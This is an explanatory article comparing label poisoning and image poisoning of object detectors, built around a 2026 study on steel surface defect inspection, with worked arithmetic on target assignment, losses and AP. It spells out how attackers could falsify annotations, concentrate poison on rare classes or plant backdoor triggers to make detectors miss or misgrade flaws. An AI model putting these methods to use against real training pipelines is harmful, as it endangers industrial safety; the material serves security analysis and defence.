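# Label Poisoning and Image Poisoning of Object Detectors, and Why Their Effects Differ

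## What an object detector learns from, and what an attacker can corrupt

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and outputs a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it finds. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians, and steel mills use them to find surface flaws. Developers train the model on a large set of images and annotations, from which it learns what a pedestrian or a scratch looks like. Each annotation records one object's class label and the coordinates of its bounding box.

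In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with that training set to influence the detector. Label poisoning corrupts only the annotations, and image poisoning corrupts only the pixels. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) reports serious damage from false annotations and little from altered images, even though the detector learns from the pairing of the two.

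### One image through training

For a photograph 640 pixels square that contains one car, the annotation file holds five values: the class, "car", and the coordinates of two corners of a box, say (100, 100) and (300, 200). *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives this format for a detector's training labels.

The detector makes a prediction at each of a fixed set of candidate locations spread over the whole image, regardless of where the car is. One example is YOLO26, the latest in a family of fast detectors that *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls the most widely deployed in industry for real-time work. It lays three grids over the image, with points spaced 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart. On a 640 × 640 image, that makes 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 candidates, and the detector outputs one box and a set of class scores for each. Roughly 410 of the candidates lie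 inside the car's box.

The next step in training, called target assignment, determines which of the 8,400 candidates should have predicted the car and which should have predicted background. Most versions of this step use a measure of overlap called intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose a candidate predicts a box of the right size but 40 pixels too far to the right. The predicted and correct boxes share 160 × 100 = 16,000 square pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

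*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes an influential older detector that places nine reference boxes, called anchors, of different shapes and sizes at each location. An anchor is labelled positive, and trained to predict the object, if its IoU with an annotated box is above 0.7 or is the highest of any anchor. Any other anchor is labelled negative, and trained to predict background, if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. Training ignores the rest.

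Newer detectors often let the model's own predictions help decide. In the rule that Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *TOOD*, introduced, each candidate gets an alignment value

t = s^α × u^β

where s is its class score, u is the IoU between its predicted box and the annotated one, and the exponents set how much each counts. For every annotated object, the m candidates with the highest t become positives and all the rest become negatives. YOLO26 uses this rule with ten positives per object in one of its two output branches and a single positive in the other. In the ten-positive branch, then, the car photograph yields 10 candidates that must predict a car and 8,390 that must predict background.

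The rule considers only grid points inside the annotated box. A box less than 8 pixels across may contain none, in which case the object contributes nothing to training. Jocher and colleagues address this by treating any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when choosing the candidates.

*Bridging the Gap Between Anchor-based and Anchor-free Detection* (2019) concluded that two main families of single-pass detectors differ essentially in how they define positives and negatives. This matters for poisoning because training relies on the annotation file alone to determine which objects an image contains, so a clearly visible car with no record in that file counts as background.

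Once every candidate has a target, the training program computes a loss, a number that grows as predictions move away from their targets. The class loss compares each candidate's class scores with its target. With the usual formula, binary cross-entropy, a candidate that gives "car" a score of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 if its target is "car" and about 2.3 if its target is background. The box loss compares the predicted box with the annotated one, typically using a variant of IoU. *Efficient Brood Cell Detection in Layer Trap Nests for Bees and Wasps* (2026) explains that in the YOLO family, every prediction counts toward the class loss, but only those responsible for an object count toward the box loss.

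The total is a weighted sum:

L = λ₁ × (class loss) + λ₂ × (box loss)

Some detectors add a third term for whether any object is present. The designers choose the weights. Ren and colleagues chose theirs so that the two parts counted about equally, and found that results hardly changed over a wide range of weights. The program then adjusts the model's internal parameters slightly to reduce L, moves on to other images, and goes through the whole set many times.

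### How researchers score a detector

An evaluator scores the detector on test images that were not used in training. A prediction counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object is at least some minimum, often 0.5. The evaluator sorts all the predictions for one class by confidence and works down the list, tracking precision, the share of predictions so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. The area under the curve of precision plotted against recall is the average precision, or AP, for that class.

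*Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a test set contains ten objects of a class and the detector makes ten predictions, nine correct and one false.

- If the false prediction has the lowest confidence, precision stays at 1 while recall climbs to 0.9. The tenth object is never found, so AP is 0.9.
- If the false prediction has the highest confidence, precision starts at 0 and climbs through 1/2 and 2/3 to 9/10. The standard calculation credits each level of recall with the best precision at that level or beyond, here 0.9 throughout. AP is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

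The two cases differ only in the order of their predictions. The scores affect AP only through that order, a point Jena and colleagues take from *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018). Halving all ten scores would leave the order, and therefore AP, unchanged.

That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but it can be misleading about the effects of poisoning. A detection system in a factory or a car usually acts only on predictions above a fixed confidence threshold. If poisoning lowered every score for a class from around 0.8 to around 0.4, a system with a threshold of 0.5 would stop reporting that class, even though its AP had not changed. Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023) saw confidence fall when they trained detectors on faulty annotations, and warned in *Universal Noise Annotation* that AP may not fully reflect the drop.

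Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of AP over all classes. Many papers also average over IoU thresholds, following COCO, a large public dataset of everyday photographs that is the field's standard test. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) describes the COCO version, which uses ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box that sat 40 pixels too far right, with its IoU of 0.67, would count as correct at four of the ten thresholds and as an error at the other six. The averaged score therefore penalizes imprecise boxes that count as correct at 0.5.

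Averaging over classes can hide damage as well. If a detector has ten classes and the AP of one falls from 0.8 to zero, mAP drops by only 0.08. With eighty classes it drops by 0.01, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs.

### Four ways to falsify an annotation

Ryoo and colleagues sort annotation errors into four types, and each leaves a different mark on target assignment. In the car photograph, an attacker could do any of the following:

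- Change the class, so that "car" becomes "truck". The positives still sit on the car, but the class loss now rewards "truck" and penalises "car".
- Move or resize the box. Different candidates may become positives, and the box loss pulls their predictions towards the wrong edges.
- Delete the record. All 8,400 candidates become negatives, including those in the middle of the car.
- Invent a record, for instance by drawing a "car" box on empty road. Up to ten candidates with nothing in front of them must now predict a car.

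Honest annotators make all of these mistakes too. In the public OpenImages collection, Ryoo and colleagues found cranberries labelled as apples, a box that cut off part of an apple, a picture in which only one of several apples had a box, and a company logo labelled as an apple. Researchers usually imitate such mistakes by adding random label noise, which means errors with no consistent direction. An attacker has no reason to make errors at random. Systematic label poisoning makes every error in the same direction, for example by renaming one class as another each time it appears.

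### Three ways to alter the pixels

Image poisoning covers a wider range of edits, and an experiment's results depend heavily on which one it used. The crudest is natural-looking degradation, such as blur, graininess or poor lighting, which requires no knowledge of the model.

Optimised noise looks much less suspicious but takes much more work to create. The attacker uses a model to calculate small changes to many pixels, chosen for their effect on training. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, describes several such methods. In feature collision, the attacker alters a training image until the model's internal representation of it matches that of another image the attacker wants misclassified. In gradient matching, the attacker looks for changes that make an ordinary training step on the poisoned image move the model in the direction the attacker wants.

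The remaining option is a visible patch, a small, conspicuous pattern placed somewhere in the picture. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested a faint wave and a corner patch on images of 1,024 pixels. The wave changed 951 pixels by at most 6 steps each on the usual 255-step brightness scale, while the patch changed only 9 pixels, but by up to 199 steps.

The literature's terms do not exactly match the division between label poisoning and image poisoning. A "clean-label" attack is image poisoning, in which the attacker changes pixels and leaves the label as it was. In a "dirty-label" attack, the attacker often changes both, so the attack's success is weak evidence about the effect of false labels on their own. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts attacks that alter both images and labels in a separate category, which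 includes most backdoor attacks.

### What attackers want, and who could do it

Some attackers want to lower the detector's overall accuracy enough to make it useless or delay its deployment. Others want one specific error, such as consistently underestimating the size of a serious flaw, and prefer that everything else work so that nobody investigates. A backdoor limits the planned error further, to images that contain a chosen pattern called the trigger. On other images, the detector behaves normally.

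Detectors can make more kinds of error than models that only name what is in a picture. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja et al., 2025), a study of military vehicle detection, lists four: the wrong class, the wrong place, too many detections, or none. It also notes that if a detector fails on an entire class without any trigger, the owner's testing will probably catch the failure.

Which data an attacker can reach depends on their place in the supply chain. Companies often send images to outside contractors for annotation, and a dishonest contractor can falsify the labels without changing the images. Anyone with write access to the label files could do the same by editing a few characters. Zhao, Lang and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter only the labels, reasoning that some customers outsource only the annotation and check the images that come back. Labels can also come from another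 model, and Dey and Islam note that whoever controls that model controls the labels.

Someone who supplies images, by contrast, controls the pixels but not necessarily the labels. Web-scale collections are often lists of links, and *SAGE* cites work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of such a collection by buying expired domain names on the list. In a set of 400 million images, that is 40,000. If the collector then has trustworthy people annotate the images, the attacker has no direct say over the labels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) treats this restriction as a defining feature of clean-label attacks. The attacker may still affect the labels indirectly, because a blurred or darkened image may lead an honest annotator to miss an object.

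An attacker with either kind of access could in principle pursue any of the three aims. The standard backdoor attack, however, requires control of both images and labels, because it puts the trigger into some training images and changes their labels to match. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels, in a model that classifies whole images.

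### A poison rate needs a denominator

Papers usually state the amount of poison as a percentage, and the reader needs to know whether it is a percentage of images, of objects, or of objects in one class. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 images with ten annotated objects each, and 600 of the 10,000 objects might be bicycles. An attacker who deletes one bicycle record from each of 500 images has poisoned 50% of the images, 5% of the objects, and 83% of the bicycles. All three figures are correct, but a reader would get a very different idea of how much access the attacker needed from each one.

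The same thing happens in published work. Zhao, Lang and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 1.5%, or 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images, but those images contained 3,645 pairs of objects that fitted the attack. Dey and Islam studied an attack that changed 1,500 of 50,000 labels, or 3%. In one version, 1,297 of the changes were to pictures of trucks, about 26% of the 5,000 in the dataset. A detector, like any classifier, learns what a truck is mostly from examples of trucks, so the share of a class that is mislabelled is often more informative than the overall rate when the attacker wants a specific error.

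The steel study's abstract gives label poisoning as under 12% of the training data and image poisoning as more than half of the samples in a class. These figures can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. In a dataset with five equally common classes, for example, half of one class is 10% of the whole dataset.

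## A direct comparison on steel defect inspection

*Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* tests both label poisoning and image poisoning on one detector and one dataset. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and VTT, the Technical Research Centre of Finland, presented it at the IEEE Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Granada in May 2026. Testing both in one study is valuable because attacks are usually hard to compare, as research groups rarely share a model, a dataset and a scoring method.

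The detector was a popular one, and the images came from industrial steel manufacturing. With each kind of poisoning, the researchers pursued three aims: to make the detector misjudge how critical a flaw is, to make it misjudge the flaw's size, and to make it miss the flaw altogether. The abstract of the steel study gives these outcomes:

| Aim | Label poisoning, under 12% of the training data | Image poisoning, over half of the samples in a class |
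|---|---|---|
| Wrong criticality | Potentially significant errors | Little impact on accuracy |
| Wrong size | Potentially significant errors | Little impact on accuracy |
| Missed flaw | No result given | No separate result given |

The abstract does not name the detector or the dataset, and it does not say how many classes there were, how common each one was, or how the researchers altered the images and annotations. It also gives no accuracy scores, so "significant" could mean that the detector misjudged one flaw in ten or nine in ten.

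The researchers describe poisoning as the most concerning security risk that machine learning brings to industry. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) cites a survey in which 28 organisations feared poisoning significantly more than other attacks on machine learning. The survey did not measure how often such attacks happen or how much damage they do.

### Converting the poison rates

At first sight, the label attack did more damage with about a quarter as much poison. But the two rates have different denominators. Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, a survey of research on labelling errors, give the formula that connects the two. They wrote it for honest mistakes, but the arithmetic is the same for an attack:

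overall rate = sum over classes of (class's share of the data) × (corrupted share of that class)

If the attacker corrupts only one class, the sum has a single term. Suppose the steel dataset had six equally common classes. Then a label attack on 12% of all the data, confined to one class, would corrupt 0.12 ÷ (1/6) = 72% of that class. An image attack on half of one class would corrupt 0.5 × (1/6) = 8.3% of all the data. The label attack would have used 1.44 times as much poison as the image attack, whether measured as a share of the class or of the whole dataset.

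The result depends heavily on how common the target class is:

| Target class's share of the data | 12% of all data, as a share of the class | Half of the class, as a share of all data |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All of it, with more than half the poison left over | 2.5% |
| 16.7% (one of six equal classes) | 72% | 8.3% |
| 24% | 50% | 12% |
| 40% | 30% | 20% |

The two rates are equal for a class that makes up 24% of the data. If a label attack had concentrated its whole 12% on any rarer class, it would have corrupted more than half of that class's labels, so the detector would have trained on more wrong labels than right ones there.

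In practice, defect classes are unlikely to be equal in size. *A Review of Steel Surface Defect Detection for Industrial Applications* (2026) counts long-tailed data, in which a few kinds of flaw are common and the rest are rare, among the field's main problems. An overall rate is most misleading for rare classes. Frénay and Verleysen warn that labels can be mostly correct across a whole dataset while hardly any are correct in one small class.

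Some attack papers report their rates this way. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of a model that sorts sounds into six classes, the attacker relabels truck recordings as cars. The poisoning rate is a share of all recordings, but every changed label comes from a truck. If trucks made up a sixth of the recordings, a rate of 5% would mislabel 30% of the truck recordings.

However, the steel researchers may not have concentrated their false labels in one class. If they spread them evenly, they poisoned 12% of each class, a much smaller share than the image attack's half of one class, although the total amount of poison would not change. The result for size is weak evidence against an even spread. Suppose an attacker halves the width of some boxes in a class. Halving 12% of them lowers the average annotated width by only 6%. Halving 72% lowers it by 36%, which is much more likely to teach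 the detector to badly underestimate the size of flaws.

Both figures are also only bounds, since "less than 12%" could mean 11% or 3%, and "more than half" could mean 51% or 90%. The comparison therefore supports the claim that false annotations did harm while altered images did little, but it can't show which attack did more harm per corrupted sample.

### Size, criticality and missed flaws

An attack on size is easy to overlook with the usual accuracy scores. Suppose a flaw measures 100 × 40 pixels and a poisoned detector draws an 80 × 32 box around the same centre. The box covers 2,560 of the flaw's 4,000 pixels, so the detector underestimates the area by 36%. The IoU is 0.64, so the detection still counts as correct at the common threshold of 0.5.

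If the detector found every flaw and shrank every box in this way, with no false alarms, its AP at that minimum would be a perfect 1. Under the COCO rule, the same predictions would pass at only three of the ten minimums and score 0.3. If the researchers scored the image attack by AP at 0.5 alone, it could have caused sizeable errors of this kind despite the reported "little impact". Judging the steel result would therefore require the errors in measured size as well as AP, for both kinds of poisoning.

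Steel also makes false boxes hard to spot. *Learning Trustworthy Model from Noisy Labels based on Rough Set* (2023) points out that a surface flaw and its background are often the same material, with similar colour and texture, so the edge between them is a region rather than a line. Honest annotators place that edge inconsistently, so an attacker who trims every box a little could pass for an annotator who judges the ends of scratches slightly differently. But the attacker's errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel out over many images as honest disagreements partly do.

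The result for criticality is harder to interpret because the abstract does not define the term. If each class stands for a grade of severity, an attacker could relabel "severe" defects as "minor". If the inspection system works out severity partly from size, false boxes alone would also cause errors in criticality, and the two reported successes would partly reflect the same effect.

The abstract does not mention missed flaws, which are arguably the worst error for an inspection system. A flaw graded as minor still appears in the records, where someone may review it. The obvious label attack to cause missed flaws is to delete annotations, which makes training treat the flaws as background. This attack may have failed, needed more than 12% of the data, or worked but been left out for lack of space. Abstracts tend to feature the strongest results, so one of the first two explanations seems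 more likely.

There is also a plausible reason why deletion would be harder than renaming. Renaming a flaw trains the detector to predict the wrong class, and the attack succeeds once that class outscores the right one. Deletion only lowers the right class's score, while every remaining annotation raises it. The detector keeps reporting the flaw until its confidence falls below the mill's threshold, so whether an attack succeeds at a given poison rate may depend on that threshold, which is set independently of the training data.

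### How strong was the image attack?

"Image poisoning" could mean anything from blurring a photograph to adding noise that an attacker has optimised, and the researchers do not specify in the abstract which they used. If they used blur or graininess, the result mainly shows that the detector tolerates poor images, particularly when nearly half of the class is still clean. If they used a strong optimised attack, the result would be much more surprising.

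Strong attacks do exist for models that classify whole images. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and Najibi (2018) used a single correctly labelled image to control how a classifier behaved when they adapted an already trained model to a new task. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) made training images that kept their original labels but were useless for learning to recognise natural ones. These results rule out a general claim that altered pixels are harmless as long as the labels are right. They don't contradict the steel study, which used a detector and left part of the class unpoisoned.

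The researchers' measure of damage could also make a strong attack look weak. If they added a small patch to half of the images in a class, the detector might learn to associate the patch with that class while still recognising ordinary flaws. Its accuracy on clean test images would hardly change, and the damage would appear only on images with the patch.

Averaging over classes could also hide damage. With six classes, a fall of 0.3 in one class's AP would lower the mean by only 0.05, which the researchers might reasonably call "little impact".

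An image attack can also turn into a label attack by accident. If the attacker smears a scratch until nobody could see it, the "scratch" annotation becomes false, even though no one edited it. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* found that some attacks said to keep images natural and properly labelled did not. To separate the effects of pixels and labels cleanly, researchers would have to check that a person could still find each flaw in the altered images.

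### Other comparisons

No other published study appears to have run label-only and image-only attacks separately on the same object detector, so the steel result has not been directly replicated.

In the closest industrial work, Liu and Lv (2026) combined label and image poisoning to attack models that classify industrial images, a task that includes defect detection. The models were trained by federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The attack program automatically generates altered images and changes the labels. Liu and Lv report an attack success rate 83.97% higher than that of earlier methods, while accuracy on the main task fell by less than 8.87%. Because every poisoned sample could have both changes, we can't tell from these figures how much of the success came from the false labels.

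For simpler classifiers, researchers have separately compared label noise with feature noise, meaning errors in the measurements that a model uses to make its prediction. *Defending the Defender* (Sheikh, Singh and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison on three medical datasets in which label noise did more harm than feature noise. In November 2024, the journal *Soft Computing* retracted the paper that reported this comparison (*Retraction Note*, Shanthini, Vinodhini and colleagues, 2024), so it should not count as evidence here, even though it would fit the steel result.

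*Noise in Datasets* (Hasan and Chu, 2022) is a better source. Hasan and Chu tested five standard classifiers on ten small public datasets of measurements, such as the chemical content of wines. In one set of experiments, they changed between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random. In another, they left the labels alone and added random noise to the measurements, with a variance of 0.5 or 0.7. The scores below are averages over the datasets. A score of 1 is perfect, and for eight of the ten datasets 0.5 is no better than guessing.

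| Classifier | 10% wrong labels | Noisy measurements (variance 0.5) | 20% wrong labels | 50% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Support vector machine | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

For all five classifiers, the noisy measurements did more harm than 10% wrong labels and less harm than 20%. Which kind of noise is worse therefore depends on how much of each the experimenter adds, and there is no standard way to equate the amounts. Without rescaling, a variance of 0.5 is large for a measurement that ranges from 0 to 1 and almost nothing for one that runs into the hundreds. Raising the variance to 0.7 lowered the scores by at most 0.01, while each extra 10% of wrong labels lowered them by 0.04 to 0.10.

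Hasan and Chu also used different software for the two sets of experiments, so small differences between the columns may not come from the noise. The steel comparison has the same difficulty with doses, because even if the label and image attacks had corrupted the same number of samples, the outcome would still depend on how severely the researchers altered each image.

Frénay and Verleysen reviewed earlier comparisons and concluded that label noise is potentially more harmful than feature noise, because each example has many features but only one label, and because features vary in importance for learning while the label is always very important. Both reasons seem to apply to detectors. A 640 by 640 pixel colour photograph contains about 1.2 million brightness values, while the annotation for a single flaw in it contains five.

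They also report an exception from one set of experiments on decision trees, where feature noise was less harmful than label noise unless it affected many features. Optimised noise on an image can affect nearly all of its features. Their survey covers only random errors and deliberately leaves out malicious labelling, so it may underestimate the harm from label attacks. An attacker who chooses which labels to falsify can do at least as much harm as the same number of random label errors.

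## What theory predicts for wrong labels and for altered images

Frénay and Verleysen expect label noise to do more harm than feature noise because each example has many features but only one label. A more direct reason is that training on a false label changes the answer a detector learns for ordinary images. When an altered image has a true label, the detector learns a correct answer for an unusual image, so the main harm is usually having one fewer ordinary example.

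### Changed answers and changed inputs

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 ordinary photographs of scratches, and an attacker changes the labels on 500 of them to "pit". Nothing in the pictures distinguishes the relabeled scratches from the rest, so the best the detector can do on a new scratch is to split its score evenly between "scratch" and "pit".

If the attacker blurs 500 photographs instead, the detector trains on 500 ordinary scratches and 500 blurred ones, all labeled "scratch". The correct label for an ordinary scratch hasn't changed, but the detector has half as many ordinary examples to learn it from, plus 500 blurred ones that may or may not help.

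The usual class losses push a detector's score towards P(label | image), the share of each label among training images that look alike. Label poisoning changes P(label | image) for ordinary images, while image poisoning leaves it unchanged for those images and instead changes P(image), how often each kind of image occurs.

Single training steps show the same asymmetry. With binary cross-entropy, each example pushes the class score up or down with a strength equal to the difference between the target and the current score. Once a detector gives scratches a score of 0.9, a correctly labelled scratch pushes the score up with a strength of only 0.1. A scratch labelled "pit" pushes the "scratch" score down with a strength of 0.9, which cancels the push from nine correct examples. A correctly labelled but blurred scratch that scores 0.6 still pushes the score up, with a strength of 0.4.

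This argument holds only if enough clean examples remain. Losing half of 1,000 scratches may do little harm, but losing half of 20 could do a lot. The model must also have enough capacity to learn both ordinary and altered scratches without getting worse at the ordinary ones, and a small model in a factory camera may lack that capacity.

The alteration also must not predict the label. If nearly every scratch image has the same faint pattern and no other image does, the detector can learn the pattern instead of the scratch. The detector has to learn what a scratch looks like if half of the scratch images lack the pattern, because it can't fit those images otherwise.

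### Renaming a class

Suppose an attacker renames a share r of class A as class B. For objects in A, the "A" score s settles where the upward pushes from true labels balance the downward pushes from false ones:

(1 − r) × (1 − s) = r × s, so s = 1 − r

The "B" score for the same objects converges to r, so it exceeds the "A" score once r passes 1/2. If the attacker spreads the false labels evenly over the K − 1 other classes, each of those classes scores only r/(K − 1), and A scores highest until r passes (K − 1)/K, or 83% with six classes.

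The difference could matter for the steel study. In the earlier example, the label attack corrupts 72% of the labels in one of six classes. If every false label were for the same wrong class, that class would score 0.72 and the right class 0.28. If the attacker spread the false labels evenly over the other five classes, each would score 0.144, and the right class would still score highest, at 0.28.

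Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) that evenly spread label errors need not make a classifier any worse if their rate is below (K − 1)/K, given unlimited data and a model whose estimated probabilities converge on the true ones. In their simulations with ten classes, accuracy fell slowly until the error rate was close to the limit. When they flipped labels from each class to one particular other class, the limit was 1/2, as the formula above predicts.

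Real datasets are finite, so the number of correct labels matters as well as their share. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that image classifiers can tolerate very high rates of wrong labels if there are enough correct ones. The number of correct labels needed grew slightly faster than the ratio of wrong to correct labels.

These thresholds apply only when every object in class A is unmistakable, and steel flaws are often ambiguous. Suppose careful inspectors would grade a certain kind of mark "severe" 60% of the time and "minor" 40% of the time. If an attacker renames a share r of the "severe" labels as "minor", the "severe" score becomes 0.6 × (1 − r), which drops below one half once r passes 17%. For marks that inspectors would grade "severe" 75% of the time, the threshold is 33%. A one-way attack can therefore change the grade of borderline flaws by renaming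 a much smaller share of labels than it would need for obvious ones.

Priebe and colleagues quote an older result that limits the total damage when there are two classes. If labels in one class flip at a rate α and labels in the other at a rate β, both below 1/2, the error in the long run can grow to

1 + 2|α − β| / (1 − 2 × max(α, β))

times the best achievable error. With α = 0.2 and β = 0, that is 1.67, enough to turn an unavoidable error of 3% into 5%. If no case is ambiguous, the best achievable error is zero and stays there.

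An attacker can do more with fewer false labels by concentrating them on objects that look alike. If long scratches make up 10% of all scratches, an attacker who renames slightly more than half of them changes only about 5% of the class's labels, yet the detector would then learn the wrong class for long scratches. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) found that label flips did the most damage when they created a false class boundary far from the true one, even at rates much lower than the tipping points for evenly spread or class-dependent errors. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) also found that errors that depend on an object's features do more harm than errors that depend only on its class.

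The balance of pushes also assumes that the detector treats similar objects as a group. A large network can instead memorise individual wrong labels, usually late in training. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations*, note that networks learn correctly labelled examples faster than wrongly labelled ones. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes two stages of training and finds that accuracy on new data suffers in the second. A detector that trains for too long could therefore do worse than the formulas suggest.

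### Shrinking or moving a box

The effect of wrong box labels depends on the loss function. Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Noise2Noise* that a model trained with squared loss learns the mean of its targets, while one trained with absolute loss learns the median. They were restoring damaged images, but the same reasoning should apply to box coordinates.

Suppose a class of flaws is 100 pixels wide and an attacker records a share r of them as 50 pixels wide. The best-fitting width for each loss would be:

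| Share of boxes halved | Squared loss (mean) | Absolute loss (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 94 | 100 |
| 30% | 85 | 100 |
| 49% | 75.5 | 100 |
| 51% | 74.5 | 50 |
| 72% | 64 | 50 |

As the share of poisoned labels grows, squared loss shifts the predicted width gradually, while absolute loss leaves it unchanged until the share reaches one half, then moves it all the way to the poisoned value. In experiments with randomly recoloured pixels, Lehtinen and colleagues found that absolute loss worked well until half of the pixels were wrong, then quickly failed. *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024) replaced some of the training targets in a CT-scan dataset with random values and found that absolute loss still performed well, while squared loss was affected most.

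Many current detectors use neither loss, and train their boxes on a variant of IoU instead. In its plain form, 1 − IoU, this loss behaves like absolute loss here. If the detector predicts a width w between 50 and 100, with the height and centre correct, its average IoU with the annotations is

(1 − r) × w/100 + r × 50/w

This curve is convex, so its highest point is always at one end. The best width is 100 when r is below one half and 50 when r is above it. An attacker who can corrupt only a third of a class's boxes might therefore have no effect on a detector trained with this loss, but reduce the width predicted by one trained with squared loss by 17%.

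None of these losses protects against an attacker who changes every box in a class, because the mean and the median are then both wrong. The steel researchers could have done this with a rare class.

Random errors are much less of a problem. If annotators misplace an edge by up to 20 pixels in either direction, with every distance equally likely, the typical error is about 12 pixels. Averaging over 100 similar objects reduces it to about 1.2 pixels. Lehtinen and colleagues show that, given enough data, noise with a mean of zero does not change the prediction that minimizes squared loss.

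The damage from a consistent shift can look sudden because of how evaluators score boxes. If a box moves by a fraction d of its width and the same fraction of its height, its IoU with the true box is

(1 − d)² / (2 − (1 − d)²)

At a 10% shift, the IoU is 0.81/1.19 = 0.68. At 20%, it is 0.64/1.36 = 0.47, just below the usual minimum of 0.5. A detector that learned to shift every box in a class by 20% would score zero AP for that class at the 0.5 threshold, even if it found every object. If the shift were 18%, all of its boxes would still count as correct.

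### Deleting a box

If an attacker deletes a random fraction r of a class's annotations, the training target for similar objects is the class in a fraction 1 − r of cases and background in the rest. This multiplies every score for the class by 1 − r, including the scores of false alarms. The ranking of detections stays the same, so AP doesn't change, but correct detections can fall below a fixed confidence threshold.

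If flaws scored 0.9 before the attack, a mill using a threshold of 0.5 would stop detecting them once the deletion rate passed 44%. With a threshold of 0.25, the rate would have to pass 72%.

Some detectors should be more resistant to deleted annotations than this. Faster R-CNN trains its first stage on only 256 of the thousands of anchors in each image, so it often skips anchors on unannotated objects. Suppose such an anchor has a one-in-ten chance of being included, while anchors on annotated objects are always included. Deleting half of the annotations would then lower the best-fitting first-stage score to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) = 0.91, rather than 0.5.

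In practice, deletions may affect some objects more than others and so change the order of the scores. If an attacker deletes only the labels of small flaws, the scores of small flaws fall, but those of large flaws and of false alarms that resemble large flaws do not. Some false alarms may then outrank real small flaws, which lowers AP.

### How one false annotation reaches many candidates

One false label gives an image classifier one wrong target, but it can give a detector several, because target assignment matches each labeled object to multiple predictions. Relabeling a single car as a truck gives 11 wrong class targets to YOLO26, one for each positive in its two output branches. A label for a car that isn't there can produce just as many, because the assignment rule picks the best-aligned candidates inside the box even if all of them fit badly.

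Moving a box also changes which candidates become positives. Under Faster R-CNN's rule, an anchor exactly over the true object normally has an IoU of 1 with the annotation and becomes a positive. If the attacker shifts the annotation horizontally by 10% of its width and vertically by 10% of its height, the IoU drops to 0.68. This is below the 0.7 minimum, so training ignores the anchor unless no other anchor fits the shifted box better.

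Random box errors don't cancel completely, partly because the detector assigns targets from each faulty box separately, before any averaging can take place. Li and colleagues moved the coordinates of every box at random by up to 40% of its width or height, which left an average IoU of 0.45 with the true boxes. Even if such errors average to zero, many of the candidates that become positives will be the wrong ones.

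A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN uses the annotations twice. The first stage proposes regions that might contain an object of any kind, and the second gives each region a class and refines its box. The effect of a false annotation depends on its type:

| False annotation | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | No direct effect | Wrong class target, and the box correction trains under the wrong class |
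| Moved box | Some wrong anchors become positives | Wrong regions count as the object, and the box target is wrong |
| Deleted box | The object counts as background | The object counts as background again, if a region still covers it |
| Invented box | Background counts as an object | Background gets a class and a box |

The box correction goes wrong in the first row because the version of Faster R-CNN that Li and colleagues describe learns a separate correction for each class. If an attacker labels a car as a truck, the detector trains its correction for trucks on the car's shape.

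Ryoo and colleagues suggest that their two-stage detectors were more sensitive to faulty annotations because they use the annotations twice. The evidence is mixed, since one of their single-stage detectors lost almost as much accuracy.

An altered photograph also affects many candidates, because they all take their input from the same pixels. But if the object is still visible and accurately annotated, all the class and box targets remain correct.

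### Augmentation and pretraining

Developers usually augment training images with random changes such as crops, flips, and shifts in brightness or colour, and move the boxes to match so that the annotations stay correct. This teaches a detector to give the same answer for many altered versions of an object, so an attacker who darkens some photographs may add little new. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, cite early work in which adding noise to training inputs improved accuracy on new data.

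Augmentation does not correct a false label. If a scratch is labeled a pit, every cropped, flipped and brightened version of it keeps that label.

Pretraining may widen the gap further. Most developers start from a model that has already learned to recognise edges, textures and common shapes from a large public dataset. Training on the new images mainly connects these features to the new classes, so blurring some of the images may not matter much. But pretraining on everyday photographs doesn't teach a model which steel flaws count as severe, so the model has learned little that would counteract a false grade.

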